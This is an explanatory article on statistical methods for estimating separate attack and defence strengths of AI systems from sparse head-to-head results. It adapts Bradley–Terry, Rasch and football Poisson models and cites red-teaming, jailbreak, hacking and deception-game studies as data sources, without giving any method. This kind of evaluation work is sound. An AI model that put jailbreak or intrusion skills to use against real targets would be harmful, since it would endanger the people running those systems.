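# Estimating separate attack and defence strengths of AI systems from few results

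## What are separate attack and defence strengths?

Attack and defence strengths are two numbers that describe how well a competitor performs in two opposed roles. Football statisticians, for example, use match results to estimate one number for a team's ability to score goals and another for its ability to prevent them. The same idea applies to AI because researchers now often test AI systems against one another, with one attacking and the other defending. A system here means an AI model together with its prompts and tools. Its attack strength is how much it raises the success rate when it attacks, and its defence strength is how much it lowers an opponent's success rate when it defends. A single overall rating, like a chess player's, combines the two abilities. Estimating them separately requires more results, and results are often few.

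### Contests with two roles

In some contests, models set problems for each other. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models each write 30 mathematics problems and attempt all the problems that the others wrote. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) paired models to take turns setting and solving programming puzzles. The setter is the attacker here, and succeeds when the problem is sound and the opponent fails to solve it. Both projects borrow from the public duels of Renaissance mathematicians. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

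In red-teaming, an attacker tries to make a target model do something its developers trained it to refuse. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 600 pairings in which one language model attacks another, and *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) covers a competition between 22 attacking and 21 defending systems.

In games with secret teams, some players deceive and others try to detect the deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, gave each model one rating as a hidden impostor and another as a crew member who must find the impostors. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, rated both sides of six such games.

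The last setting is computer security, where attacking means breaking into machines and defending means patching them. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) gave two AI teams identical vulnerable machines and fifteen minutes to attack the other team's machine while defending their own.

### The results table

The natural way to record such contests is in a table with a row for each attacker, a column for each defender, and the number of successes out of the number of attempts in each cell. In the invented example below, there are three systems, X, Y and Z, and each system attacks each of the others 20 times.

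| Attacker | against X | against Y | against Z | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 10/20 | 16/20 | 26/40 |
| Y | 10/20 | – | 4/20 | 14/40 |
| Z | 16/20 | 4/20 | – | 20/40 |
| Successes conceded | 26/40 | 14/40 | 20/40 | 60/120 |

A successful attack counts as a win for the attacker, and a failed one as a win for the defender. Three systems, X, Y and Z, each make 40 attacks on the others and face 40 from them. X wins 26 of its attacks and holds off 14 of those against it, Y wins 14 and holds off 26, and Z wins 20 and holds off 20. Each system therefore wins 40 of its 80 contests, an overall win rate of 50%. The head-to-head records are also level, since each system wins exactly 20 of its 40 contests with each of the others. Yet a company that needs a system to withstand attack should prefer Y, and a regulator worried about offensive ability should look at X first.

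In real tables, the row systems and the column systems need not be the same. Panfilov and colleagues tested 22 attackers on 29 targets and used closed commercial models only as targets. Those models have a column but no row, so the table contains no data on how well they attack. Most studies also leave the diagonal empty because they do not test a system against itself.

A results table is sparse when many cells are empty or hold few attempts. The usual reason is cost, because the number of cells grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. The 18 models in *The Token Games* form 306 ordered pairs, so Henniger and Poesia had to run 918 duels to get three for each pair. He et al. ran six episodes of every secret-team game for each pair of models, three for each way of assigning the two models to sides. A cell with three attempts can only hold 0, 1, 2 or 3 successes, and two successes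 in three are compatible with a true success probability anywhere from about 21% to 94% (a standard 95% interval). The competition in *Adaptive Adversaries* produced a much fuller table. Its organisers planned 42 battles for each of 441 pairs, and the archive holds nearly all of them.

### Odds, logits, rates and likelihood

A success probability p is the share of attempts that would succeed in the long run. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has a logit of 1.39, and 20% has a logit of −1.39.

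Logits have no upper or lower bound, which makes them a convenient scale for strengths. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns a logit back into a probability, which never exceeds 100% however large the logit. The same increase in strength changes the probability more in an even contest than in a lopsided one. For example, adding 1 to the logit raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%.

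Some contests produce counts, such as goals in football, instead of successes and failures. A rate is the expected count per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of opportunity to add to the count, measured in units such as hours, attempts or tasks. An attacker that breaks into 3 machines in 2 hours has an observed rate of 1.5 an hour. Rates can exceed 1, so models use the logarithm for rates in place of the logit they use for probabilities.

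Likelihood connects these scales to data. The likelihood of a candidate value is the probability of the observed results if that value were true. For example, X succeeded in 16 of 20 attacks on Z, and these results are 47 times as probable if the success probability is 80% as they are if it is 50%. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the value that makes the observed results most probable, which for a single cell is the observed share of successes.

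With many cells and shared strengths the analyst needs a computer, but the quantity to maximise is simple. In *Modelling Competitive Sports* (Király and Qian, 2017), one contest contributes y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the analyst adds these terms over all contests. The sum treats the contests as independent given the strengths. It can also be used with cells where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, even though the logit of such a cell is infinite. Several cells of 15 battles in *Adaptive Adversaries* have a count of 0 or 15.

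### Models with one number per competitor

The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), Fang, Han and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each competitor i has a positive strength γᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where u = log γ.

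A competitor of strength 3 beats a competitor of strength 1 three times in four. On the log scale, the win probability depends only on the difference between the two competitors' ratings u, so adding the same constant to every u changes no prediction. Analysts therefore fix the zero with a convention called an anchor, such as making all the ratings sum to zero.

Elo ratings, which chess has used since the 1960s, follow the same curve on a different scale. If one player's rating is higher by a gap of g points, that player's expected score is

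E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)).

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of about 91%, and a gap of 100 points means about 64%. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 39 models at chess, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,648 and GPT-6 Astra at 1,437. That 211-point gap gives Gemini an expected score of 77%.

What sets Elo's system apart is the way it learns. After every game,

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E),

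where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets the size of the steps. Chess commonly uses 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. Suppose a player rated 1,400 beats one rated 1,600. The expected score was 0.24, so with K = 32 the winner gains 24 points and the loser drops 24. Király and Qian show that this update is one small step uphill on the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, using only the latest game.

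Because Elo updates ratings one game at a time, the order of the games matters. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, simulated 1,000 games between two models and reshuffled the same results many times. When the models were close in ability, ratings from a single ordering were unstable, and they settled only when averaged over about 100 orderings. Letting order affect the ratings makes sense for a chess player who improves over the years, but much less for a frozen AI model. Chatbot Arena, a public site that rates models from people's votes between two answers, fits its Bradley–Terry model to all votes in one batch. According to the site, the game-by-game version never converges. Many AI papers use "Elo" for ratings that are really batch Bradley–Terry fits on Elo's scale. *The Token Games* and *SocialGym* do this, while *Among Us* uses the true game-by-game update.

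The Rasch model comes from educational testing, where Georg Rasch published it in 1960. Here a solver meets a task:

P(solver succeeds) = σ(s − d),

where s is the solver's ability and d is the task's difficulty. A solver of ability 1 facing a task of difficulty 2 succeeds 27% of the time. Xu and colleagues point out that this is the Bradley–Terry model again, with every attempt treated as a match between a solver and a problem. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies it to ordinary benchmarks, with language models in the place of pupils and benchmark questions in the place of exam items.

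The Rasch model is closer to attack and defence than the others in one respect. It measures different things on its two sides, ability for solvers and difficulty for tasks. But each participant still has a single number, because it only ever appears on one side.

### What one number leaves out

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the table for X, Y and Z gives all three systems the same rating, because every head-to-head record is level. The model therefore predicts a 50% success rate in all six cells, which is correct for two of them and wrong by 30 percentage points for the other four. More data would not help, since a thousand attempts per cell in the same proportions would give the same ratings with more confidence.

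A simple factorised rate model gives each system two numbers on the logit scale, a for attack and d for defence. The logit of the success probability is the attacker's a minus the defender's d. With X at a = 1.39 and d = −1.39, Y at a = −1.39 and d = 1.39, and Z at zero for both, the model reproduces every cell exactly. For example, X attacking Z has a logit of 1.39, which is 80%, and Z attacking Y has a logit of −1.39, which is 20%. The observed results are about five million times as probable under these values as under three equal ratings.

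Under this rule, when two systems attack each other equally often, the one with the larger total a + d wins more of the contests. The single rating tracks that total, which is zero for X, Y and Z, and does not record the balance between a and d. He and colleagues make the same point about secret-team games, where a rating for the whole game does not show which skill a model has. If three systems beat each other in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, no set of single ratings can reproduce the pattern, as Fang and colleagues note, and neither can pairs of attack and defence strengths under the a − d rule.

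Raw success rates in each role, which Henniger and Poesia report alongside their Elo ratings, work fairly well when the table of results is full and balanced. In a sparse table they mislead, because a system's rate depends on which opponents it happened to face. If Z had attacked only X, its attack success rate would be 80%, and if it had attacked only Y, 20%, even though Z itself would be the same. Fitted strengths can correct for this by using other systems' results to estimate how well X and Y defend.

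Sometimes there are no such other results. The duel of 1535 gives two cells, with thirty failures for Fior as a solver and none for Tartaglia. Tartaglia may have set very hard problems, or Fior may have been a weak solver whom anybody could have stumped. Telling which would require results from a third mathematician who attempted Tartaglia's problems or set some for Fior.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fits two numbers for each of eight language models, one for answering questions and one for posing questions that defeat other models. In any such table, the best pairs of numbers should account for the results used in the fit and also predict contests left out of it. A high likelihood on the fitted results is not enough, because a statistical model with extra numbers can always match those results at least as closely as one with fewer.

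## How does a factorised rate model estimate them?

The simplest factorised rate model applies to contests that produce counts, such as goals in a match or machines broken into in an hour. Each attacker i has an attack number αᵢ and each defender j has a vulnerability vⱼ. Both are positive, and the model multiplies them:

expected successes of i against j = Eᵢⱼ × αᵢ × vⱼ

Eᵢⱼ is the exposure, the amount of opportunity i had to attack j. Vulnerability is the reverse of defence strength, so a system that concedes a lot has a high vulnerability. An attacker with an attack number of 4 should average 4 successes per unit of exposure against a defender with a vulnerability of 1, and 12 against a defender with a vulnerability of 3.

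Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(expected successes) = log Eᵢⱼ + μ + aᵢ − dⱼ

Attack strength aᵢ is the logarithm of the attack number, defence strength dⱼ is minus the logarithm of the vulnerability, and μ is a constant that sets the general level of scoring. Doubling every attack number and halving every vulnerability would change no prediction, so the analyst has to fix the scale with an anchor, for example by making the attack strengths and the defence strengths each sum to zero.

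The model also needs a rule for how far actual counts stray from the expected ones. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution. If the expected count is λ, the probability of exactly y successes is

P(y) = e^(−λ) λ^y / y!

If the count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, the attacker scores nothing 13.5% of the time and five or more 5% of the time. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. The distribution applies if successes arrive independently, meaning that one success does not change the chance of the next. The rate may rise and fall during a contest, because only the final total matters. Hacking can easily break the independence condition. An agent that steals a password on one machine may get into three others with it, so successes come in bunches and the totals vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.

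### Misreadings and goals

Researchers in educational testing used this model decades before it was applied to football. Georg Rasch developed it in 1952 and published it in 1960, in the same book as his better-known model for right and wrong answers (Baghaei and Doebler, 2019, *Introduction to the Rasch Poisson Counts Model*). His data were the mistakes children made when reading texts aloud. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, Rasch (1961) explained that the number of misreadings follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the child's inability multiplied by the text's difficulty.

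*Applications of a Bayesian Poisson Model for Misreadings* (Jansen, 1984) retraces how Rasch derived the model. A reader has a small chance of misreading each word in a long text. If that chance is a reader's factor times a word's factor, the total number of misreadings is approximately Poisson, and its mean is also a product of two factors. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that makes hundreds of attempts on a target with a small chance of success each time.

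Rasch also found a way to test the model without knowing any of the strengths. For children with the same total number of misreadings, the model predicts how the misreadings divide between the texts, regardless of how well the children read. If one text accounts for 40% of strong readers' mistakes, it should also account for 40% of weak readers' mistakes. Rasch reported that his observations passed this test "beautifully". The equivalent test for AI systems would check whether strong and weak attackers spread their successes over the same targets in the same proportions.

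Maher (1982), in *Modelling association football scores*, applied the two factors to football, giving each team attack and defence parameters. Earlier writers had rejected the Poisson distribution for football scores in favour of one with more spread. Maher found that independent Poisson counts described the scores reasonably well, with small systematic errors, and that allowing a correlation of 0.2 between the two teams' scores improved the fit. A football model also needs a term for playing at home, which adds to the logarithm of the home team's rate.

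Lee (1997), in *Modeling Scores in the Premier League*, fitted the model to the 380 matches of the 1995/96 season. For Manchester United at home to Arsenal, the general level is 0.0165, the home term 0.3518, United's attack strength 0.4041 and Arsenal's defence strength 0.4075. United's log rate is 0.0165 + 0.3518 + 0.4041 − 0.4075 = 0.3649, so their expected score is exp(0.3649) = 1.44 goals. The same calculation for Arsenal, without the home term, gives 0.76 goals. Multiplying the two teams' Poisson probabilities gives the probability of each score, and adding these up by result gives United a 53% chance of winning, a 27% chance of a draw and a 20% chance of losing. Lee also simulated the season 1,000 times. United, who won the real season, finished top in 38% of the simulations, and Liverpool, who came third in the real season, finished top in 33%.

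The model still forecasts well. *Analysis of a double Poisson model for predicting football results in Euro 2020* (Penn and Donnelly, 2022) describes a version with no home term that won the Royal Statistical Society's prediction competition for that tournament. Given the matches that took place, 47 of the 48 totals (goals scored and goals conceded for each of the 24 teams) fell inside the model's 95% prediction intervals. If anything, the intervals were too wide. The squared errors summed to about 178, compared with about 292 expected from Poisson variation, so real scores varied less than the model assumed.

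### The fitting loop

Maximum likelihood gives a short recipe for the two sets of numbers. Leaving out terms that do not depend on them, the log-likelihood of a table of counts yᵢⱼ is the sum over all cells of

yᵢⱼ log(αᵢvⱼ) − Eᵢⱼαᵢvⱼ

Suppose for a moment that the vulnerabilities are known. Changing αᵢ then affects only i's own row. The log-likelihood is highest where its slope in αᵢ is zero, which happens when

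αᵢ = (all successes scored by i) / (sum over opponents j of Eᵢⱼvⱼ).

The denominator adds up the vulnerabilities that i faced, each multiplied by its exposure. Now suppose instead that the attack numbers are known. By the same argument,

vⱼ = (all successes conceded by j) / (sum over opponents i of Eᵢⱼαᵢ).

In practice the analyst knows neither set, and so alternates between them:

1. Set every vulnerability to 1.
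2. Compute every attack number from the vulnerabilities.
3. Compute every vulnerability from the new attack numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the ratios between the numbers stop changing.

Each step picks the best values for one side given the other, so the likelihood can never fall. Penn and Donnelly point out that once both equations hold, the model's expected numbers of successes scored and conceded by each team equal the actual numbers. The model therefore always matches the row and column totals, so any failure must show up in the individual cells.

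### A worked example

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, each attack each of the other two once, in sessions of equal length, and the count for each session is the number of machines the attacker breaks into.

| Attacker | against A | against B | against C | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| B | 2 | – | 6 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Conceded | 3 | 10 | 18 | 31 |

Every exposure is 1. Starting with all vulnerabilities at 1, A's attack number is 20/(1 + 1) = 10, B's is 8/2 = 4 and C's is 3/2 = 1.5. A conceded 3 successes to attackers whose attack numbers add up to 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, so its vulnerability is 3/5.5 = 0.55. B's is 10/(10 + 1.5) = 0.87 and C's is 18/(10 + 4) = 1.29. The second round recalculates the attack numbers from these vulnerabilities. The table below shows how the ratios settle, with C's attack number and A's vulnerability set to 1.

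| Round | Attack, A : B : C | Vulnerability, A : B : C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 : 2.67 : 1 | 1 : 1.59 : 2.36 |
| 2 | 4.38 : 2.06 : 1 | 1 : 1.90 : 2.85 |
| 3 | 4.07 : 2.01 : 1 | 1 : 1.98 : 2.97 |
| 4 | 4.01 : 2.00 : 1 | 1 : 2.00 : 2.99 |
| 5 | 4.00 : 2.00 : 1 | 1 : 2.00 : 3.00 |

The loop arrives at attack numbers of 4 : 2 : 1 and vulnerabilities of 1 : 2 : 3, whose products reproduce every cell. For example, A against C is 4 × 3 = 12, and C against B is 1 × 2 = 2.

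The raw totals exaggerate the differences between the systems. The fitted model makes C three times as vulnerable as A, but C conceded six times as many successes (A, B and C conceded 3, 10 and 18). This is because C faced A and B, whose attack strengths add up to 6, while A faced B and C, whose attack strengths add up to 3. Dividing each system's successes conceded by the total attack strength it faced gives 18/6 = 3 for C and 3/3 = 1 for A. The totals also exaggerate A's advantage in attack. A had 20 successes to C's 3, a ratio of nearly seven, partly because A never had to attack itself, the best defender of the three.

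The raw totals give the wrong ratios here only because the diagonal is empty. If each system had also attacked a copy of itself and scored what the model predicts (4, 4 and 3), the totals conceded would be 7, 14 and 21, exactly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, and the totals scored would be 24, 12 and 6. Rasch had a full table, because every child in his analysis had read every text, and in a full table the totals alone give the estimates. Lee's league had an empty diagonal, since no club plays itself, and the raw averages put the teams in the right order but gave the wrong ratios. When some cells off the diagonal are also empty, the raw averages can get even the order wrong.

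An exact fit is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Three systems produce six counts, and the model has five free numbers to match them with, because one of its six numbers only sets the scale. The table could therefore have contradicted the model in only one way. Under the model, the expected counts for A on B, B on C and C on A must have the same product as those for A on C, C on B and B on A, because both products contain every attack number and every vulnerability once. The observed counts meet this condition exactly, since 8 × 6 × 1 and 12 × 2 × 2 both equal 48. The counts are also so small that chance alone could easily have produced quite different ratios. For example, C's one success against A is compatible with an expected value anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 (a 95% interval).

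### Choosing the exposure

Suppose A had attacked B for two sessions instead of one, and scored 16. B would then have conceded 18 in all, the same as C, so the two would look equally vulnerable if we compared only totals. The loop accounts for the extra session because it counts A's attack strength twice in B's denominator. B faced A twice and C once, so the denominator is 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9, and B's estimate is still 18/9 = 2.

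The choice of exposure unit changes what the attack strength measures. Suppose two attackers break into the same number of machines in an hour, one with 50 attempts and the other with 1,000. Their attack strengths are equal if exposure is measured in hours, but the first is 20 times as strong if it is measured in attempts. Somebody worried about real intrusions may care more about successes per hour or per dollar, while somebody studying how persuasive a jailbreak prompt is will want successes per attempt. Strengths fitted with different units are not directly comparable.

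The model also assumes that doubling the exposure doubles the number of successes. This assumption fails if the number of possible successes is limited. For example, an attacker cannot find a fourth flaw in a machine that has only three, however long the attack lasts.

### When one opponent is very weak

An attack number is a total divided by the summed vulnerabilities of the opponents faced, so one extremely vulnerable opponent can dominate the sum. Penn and Donnelly had this problem with San Marino when they fitted results between 55 European national teams from July 2018 to May 2021. San Marino's estimated vulnerability was by far the highest, and its attack number was close to zero.

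Matches against San Marino then strongly affected the attack numbers of the teams that had played it, but barely affected those of other teams. Cyprus had scored 9 goals in two games against San Marino, 36% of its goals in 27 games, and so looked stronger than it was. The model predicted that Belgium and England would average 9.1 and 8.8 goals a game against San Marino. They averaged 6.5 and 5.0, which lowered their attack numbers, although winning 5–0 is hardly a sign of a weak attack, since strong sides ease off. Penn and Donnelly removed San Marino's matches, and the predictions for the tournament improved slightly.

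A red-teaming table can include a defender as weak as San Marino is in football, such as a small, old model that nearly every attacker breaks. The results against it are little help in identifying the best attackers, yet they carry great weight under the count model. In red teaming, the distortion also arises because no attacker can succeed on more than 100% of its attempts.

### Successes out of a number of attempts

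Suppose each session in the worked example had exactly 20 attempts, so that A succeeded in 12 of 20 against C. If a fourth system, D, had twice A's attack number, the count model would predict 24 successes for D in 20 attempts against C, which is impossible.

The remedy is the logit form already used for X, Y and Z, with the constant μ added:

logit(pᵢⱼ) = μ + aᵢ − dⱼ

The number of successes in n attempts follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The odds of success replace the rate and equal the product of an attack factor and a vulnerability factor. Rasch's model for right and wrong answers has the same form.

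At the maximum of the likelihood, the expected successes in each row and column again equal the observed ones. Simple division no longer gives the next value of aᵢ, so the computer searches for the value at which the fitted row total matches the observed one, does the same for each dⱼ, and repeats both steps. Any standard logistic regression program will do this.

For the table of 20 attempts per cell, the logit model fits almost as well as the count model, with expected successes that differ from the observed ones by less than 0.1 in every cell. Expressed as multipliers of the odds, its strengths are 6.4 : 1.9 : 1 for attack and 1 : 1.9 : 4.1 for vulnerability. The order of the systems is the same, but A's lead over C in attack grows from a factor of 4 to 6.4, because odds increase faster than probabilities as p rises. This table is too small to determine which scale is right, and only results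 between real systems can show whether attack and defence combine on either scale.

If each cell had instead held 1,000 attempts with the same success counts, no success rate would exceed 1.2%, and the logit model's ratios would be within 1% of 4 : 2 : 1 and 1 : 2 : 3. The two models give nearly the same ratios in this case because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when probabilities are small.

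| Success probability | Odds | Excess of the odds over the probability | Poisson standard error is too large by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 1.000 | 100% | 41% |
| 80% | 4.000 | 400% | 124% |

The last column arises because the variance of a binomial count is 1 − p times that of a Poisson count with the same mean. The Poisson model is therefore a fair approximation when the success rate is low in every cell, up to perhaps 10%. It is also the natural choice when the number of attempts is unknown or has no meaning, as with goals. The logit form is better when some attackers succeed nearly every time, as in the cells of *Adaptive Adversaries* with 15 wins in 15 battles.

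Both forms have trouble with a system that never succeeds. Its attack number is zero, so its attack strength on the log scale is minus infinity. Jansen notes the same problem for a child who makes no mistakes. The usual solution is to use outside information about plausible values.

### The low-score correction

Dixon and Coles (1997), in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, made two changes to Maher's model. They fitted the modified model to English league and cup matches from 1992 to 1995 and tested it against bookmakers' odds for the following season. Petretta, Schiavon and Diquigiovanni (2022), in *On the dependence in football match outcomes*, write that the betting industry still uses it as a reference.

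Maher's model with independent counts predicts too few draws. Dixon and Coles therefore multiplied the probabilities of four low scores by correction factors. These factors depend on a new parameter, ρ, and on the expected goals of the home side (λₕ) and the away side (λₐ). The table gives an example with λₕ = 1, λₐ = 1.5 and ρ = −0.1.

| Score, home–away | Multiplier | Independent Poisson | After correction |
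|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 1 − λₕλₐρ | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| 1–0 | 1 + λₐρ | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| 0–1 | 1 + λₕρ | 12.3% | 11.1% |
| 1–1 | 1 − ρ | 12.3% | 13.5% |

The corrections cancel out, so each side's goals still follow a Poisson distribution with the same mean, and only the dependence between the two sides' scores changes.

Petretta and colleagues argue that the correction is too narrow. In 9,130 matches from the top five European leagues between 2014 and 2019, they found that home and away goals were also linked at higher scores. For example, 4–4 draws happened about half as often as independence would imply. This evidence is weakened by the mix of strong and weak teams in the data. Strong teams tend to score many goals against weak ones and concede few, which produces a negative correlation across matches even if the two scores are independent once the teams' strengths are known. Petretta and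 colleagues recognise this problem, but they could not test the link for each pair of teams because a pair meets only twice a season.

This correction is unnecessary for most AI contests. In a typical red-teaming study, X's attacks on Z and Z's attacks on X are separate runs at separate times, so there is no joint score and neither run can affect the other.

Simultaneous hacking contests are the exception, because one team's success could well go together with its opponent's failure. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), two teams of AI agents attack each other's machines and defend their own for 20 minutes. Each team has one agent for attack and one for defence on every machine, and the two share what they learn. A team that discovers a flaw can therefore exploit it on its opponent's machines and patch it on its own.

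Ties dominated those matches, but that doesn't necessarily call for a correction like that of Dixon and Coles. If each side is expected to score only 0.2 successes per machine, independent Poisson counts already produce ties about 70% of the time, nearly all of them 0–0. Showing that the two sides' scores are linked would require both scores on each machine and more ties than the fitted rates predict. The matches covered ten machines, far too few to detect shifts of one or two percentage points like those in the table above.

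### Less weight for old matches

The other change gives recent matches more weight. Dixon and Coles wanted to estimate a team's strength on the day of its next match, so they weighted each earlier match by e^(−ξt), where t is the match's age and ξ sets how quickly old results fade. In the fitting loop, the weight multiplies both the successes and the exposure of that match. They chose ξ by trying different values, predicting wins, draws and losses from earlier matches only, and keeping the value that gave the highest probabilities to the actual results.

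A half-life is an easier way to express the same weighting. With a half-life of a year, a match from last year counts half as much as one played today, and a match from three years ago counts an eighth as much. Ley, Van de Wiele and Van Eetvelde (2017), in *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength*, looked for the half-life that gave the best predictions when each team has separate attack and defence strengths. For the independent Poisson model, it was 390 days in the English Premier League and three and a half years for national teams, who play less often. Penn and Donnelly used a cruder rule, ignoring every match before the end of the 2018 World Cup.

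This weighting makes sense for football because players age, leave and get injured. Like Elo's game-by-game updates, it makes much less sense for a frozen AI model run with the same prompt, tools and settings. Applying the Premier League half-life to such a model would cut a year-old result to 52% of its weight for no benefit, which is a serious loss when there are few results.

The version behind a name does change, so *Schedule, Rank, Profile* treats every version as a separate player. In its chess ratings, Gemini 3.5 Flash has 1,343, Gemini 3.6 Flash 1,226, Gemini 3.7 Flash 1,399 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 1,459. The drop from 3.5 to 3.6 is too large to be chance, since the 95% intervals do not overlap. A single "Gemini Flash" rating that gradually faded old games would have lagged behind each of these changes. Separate ratings avoid this lag but need more games, because each new version starts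 with no results.

Strictly, a new system prompt also makes a new system, with its own attack and defence strengths. An analyst with limited data can instead add a term for the prompt or test condition, just as Maher's model has a term for playing at home. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a study of attempts to exploit AI customer-service agents, does this with a logistic regression that adjusts for the business scenario and the AI model that judged whether the attack worked. To compare target models fairly, it predicts the attack success rate for each across the full set of scenarios and judges, then averages the predictions.

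Adding such a term assumes that the condition shifts every model by the same amount on the logit scale. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) relaxes this assumption. Its model of attack success lets each target's vulnerability depend on the combination of the prompt's language and format, which requires estimating many more parameters.

Fading old results is useful when outsiders cannot tell which version of a system they are testing. Developers can alter a commercial model, or the filters around it, without changing its name. If the date of a change is known, the analyst can treat the model as a new system from that date. If it is not, a half-life is a reasonable guard against stale results. The best way to choose the half-life is to check which value best predicts later results, as Dixon and Coles did.

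## When do the results determine the estimates?

A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. Attack and defence strengths are never fully identifiable, because no results table determines the zero of the scale. Tables with many empty cells can leave much more undetermined.

### The free scale and its anchors

The freedom to double every attack number and halve every vulnerability extends to any positive number c:

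(c × αᵢ) × (vⱼ / c) = αᵢ × vⱼ

On the log or logit scale, this change adds log c to every attack strength and every defence strength, so each difference aᵢ − dⱼ stays the same and more data cannot determine c. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) describes the same freedom in the general problem of multiplying a table's rows and columns by constants until the rows and columns add up to given totals. The fitting loop solves this problem for the table of exposures.

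A reference anchor removes this freedom by fixing one system's value. Xu and colleagues, for example, set the solver rating of Grok-4.1-fast-high to 1500. A sum-to-zero anchor instead makes the strengths on one side average zero. If the model also has a general level μ, each side needs its own anchor, because adding 1 to every attack strength and subtracting 1 from μ changes no prediction either.

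A second anchor does harm when the model has no general level μ. In the baseline model of *A Bayesian inference approach for determining player abilities in soccer* (Whitaker, Silva and Edwards, 2017), the attack parameters and the defence parameters each sum to zero, and there is a home term but no μ. Together, the two constraints force the away side's log rate to average zero over all pairings, so the typical away rate is one goal a match. English away sides do score about one goal a match, so the restriction does little harm in football. In a red-teaming table with exposure measured in attempts, it would force a typical rate of one success per attempt.

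The choice of anchor does not change the difference between two attackers' strengths or the predicted success rate of any attacker against any defender. An attacker that is 0.7 stronger than another on the logit scale has about twice the odds of success against every defender. A single strength of 0.7 can be interpreted only if the reader knows where the zero is.

The choice of anchor affects both the ratings and their standard errors. Suppose five attackers have strengths that sum to zero, and a sixth joins that is 3 above their average. Under a sum-to-zero anchor, the ratings of the other five each fall by 0.5, although none of them has changed. A reference anchor avoids this, but it adds the reference system's uncertainty to every other system's rating. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximate formula for the size of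 this effect in large tables. If the reference has 20 attempts and another system has 200, all in even contests, the second system's standard error is about 0.47 with the reference anchor and 0.14 when the ratings on its side sum to zero.

The standard error of the difference between two systems is the same under every anchor, so the standard errors of individual ratings under the reference anchor make comparisons between well-tested systems look much less certain than they are. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) proved in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that the sum-to-zero anchor gives the smallest total variance of any linear anchor, and they recommend it. If a reference is needed to compare ratings over time, it should be a system with many results.

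### Does a system attack better than it defends?

The free scale makes it ambiguous whether a system is stronger at attack or defence. One reading is relative to the other systems. If the attack strengths and the defence strengths each sum to zero, a system with a = 1 and d = 0.2 is further above the average attacker than above the average defender. This comparison can change when other systems enter or leave.

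The other reading is the predicted result of the system attacking a copy of itself, with logit μ + aᵢ − dᵢ. If this is positive, the attack is predicted to succeed more than half the time. The choice of anchor doesn't affect this prediction, but the contest rules do, since μ rises with anything that makes attacking easier for everyone, such as more attempts or a longer time limit.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how far the rules can move this level. They had the four best problem-setting models write mathematics problems in different ways. When the models wrote each problem in a single step, solvers failed on 5.1% of 432 attempts. When the models first wrote their own instructions and then revised the problem to make it harder, solvers failed on 25.0%, a rise of 1.8 on the logit scale. If the rise were the same for every setter, a model whose problems defeated a copy of itself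 20% of the time under the first procedure would defeat it 61% of the time under the second. The model would then appear to be a better setter than solver, although its strengths had not changed.

Likewise, in the football models of Ley and colleagues, a team's predicted score against an equal opponent depends on the general level of scoring and on the venue. Anyone who claims that a system is "better at attack" should therefore specify which of the two readings they mean and, if it is the second, which rules they assume.

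### Counting what a sparse table determines

The attacker-defender graph shows what else the results leave undetermined. It has one point for each attacker and one for each defender, and a line joins an attacker to a defender if the table has a result for that pair. A system that plays both roles has two points, joined only if the system has attacked itself. A piece of the graph is a point together with every point that can be reached from it along the lines.

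The number of quantities that the results determine is

attackers + defenders − pieces

Each attacker and each defender is a point, and a line joins two points if their cell has data. Each line fixes one sum, μ + aᵢ − dⱼ. Joining n points into one piece takes at least n − 1 lines, which fix n − 1 sums. The predicted value for any further line inside the piece follows from these, so that line can test the model but cannot determine anything new. No line joins two separate pieces, so adding the same constant to every attack and defence strength in one piece does not change the predictions for cells that have data.

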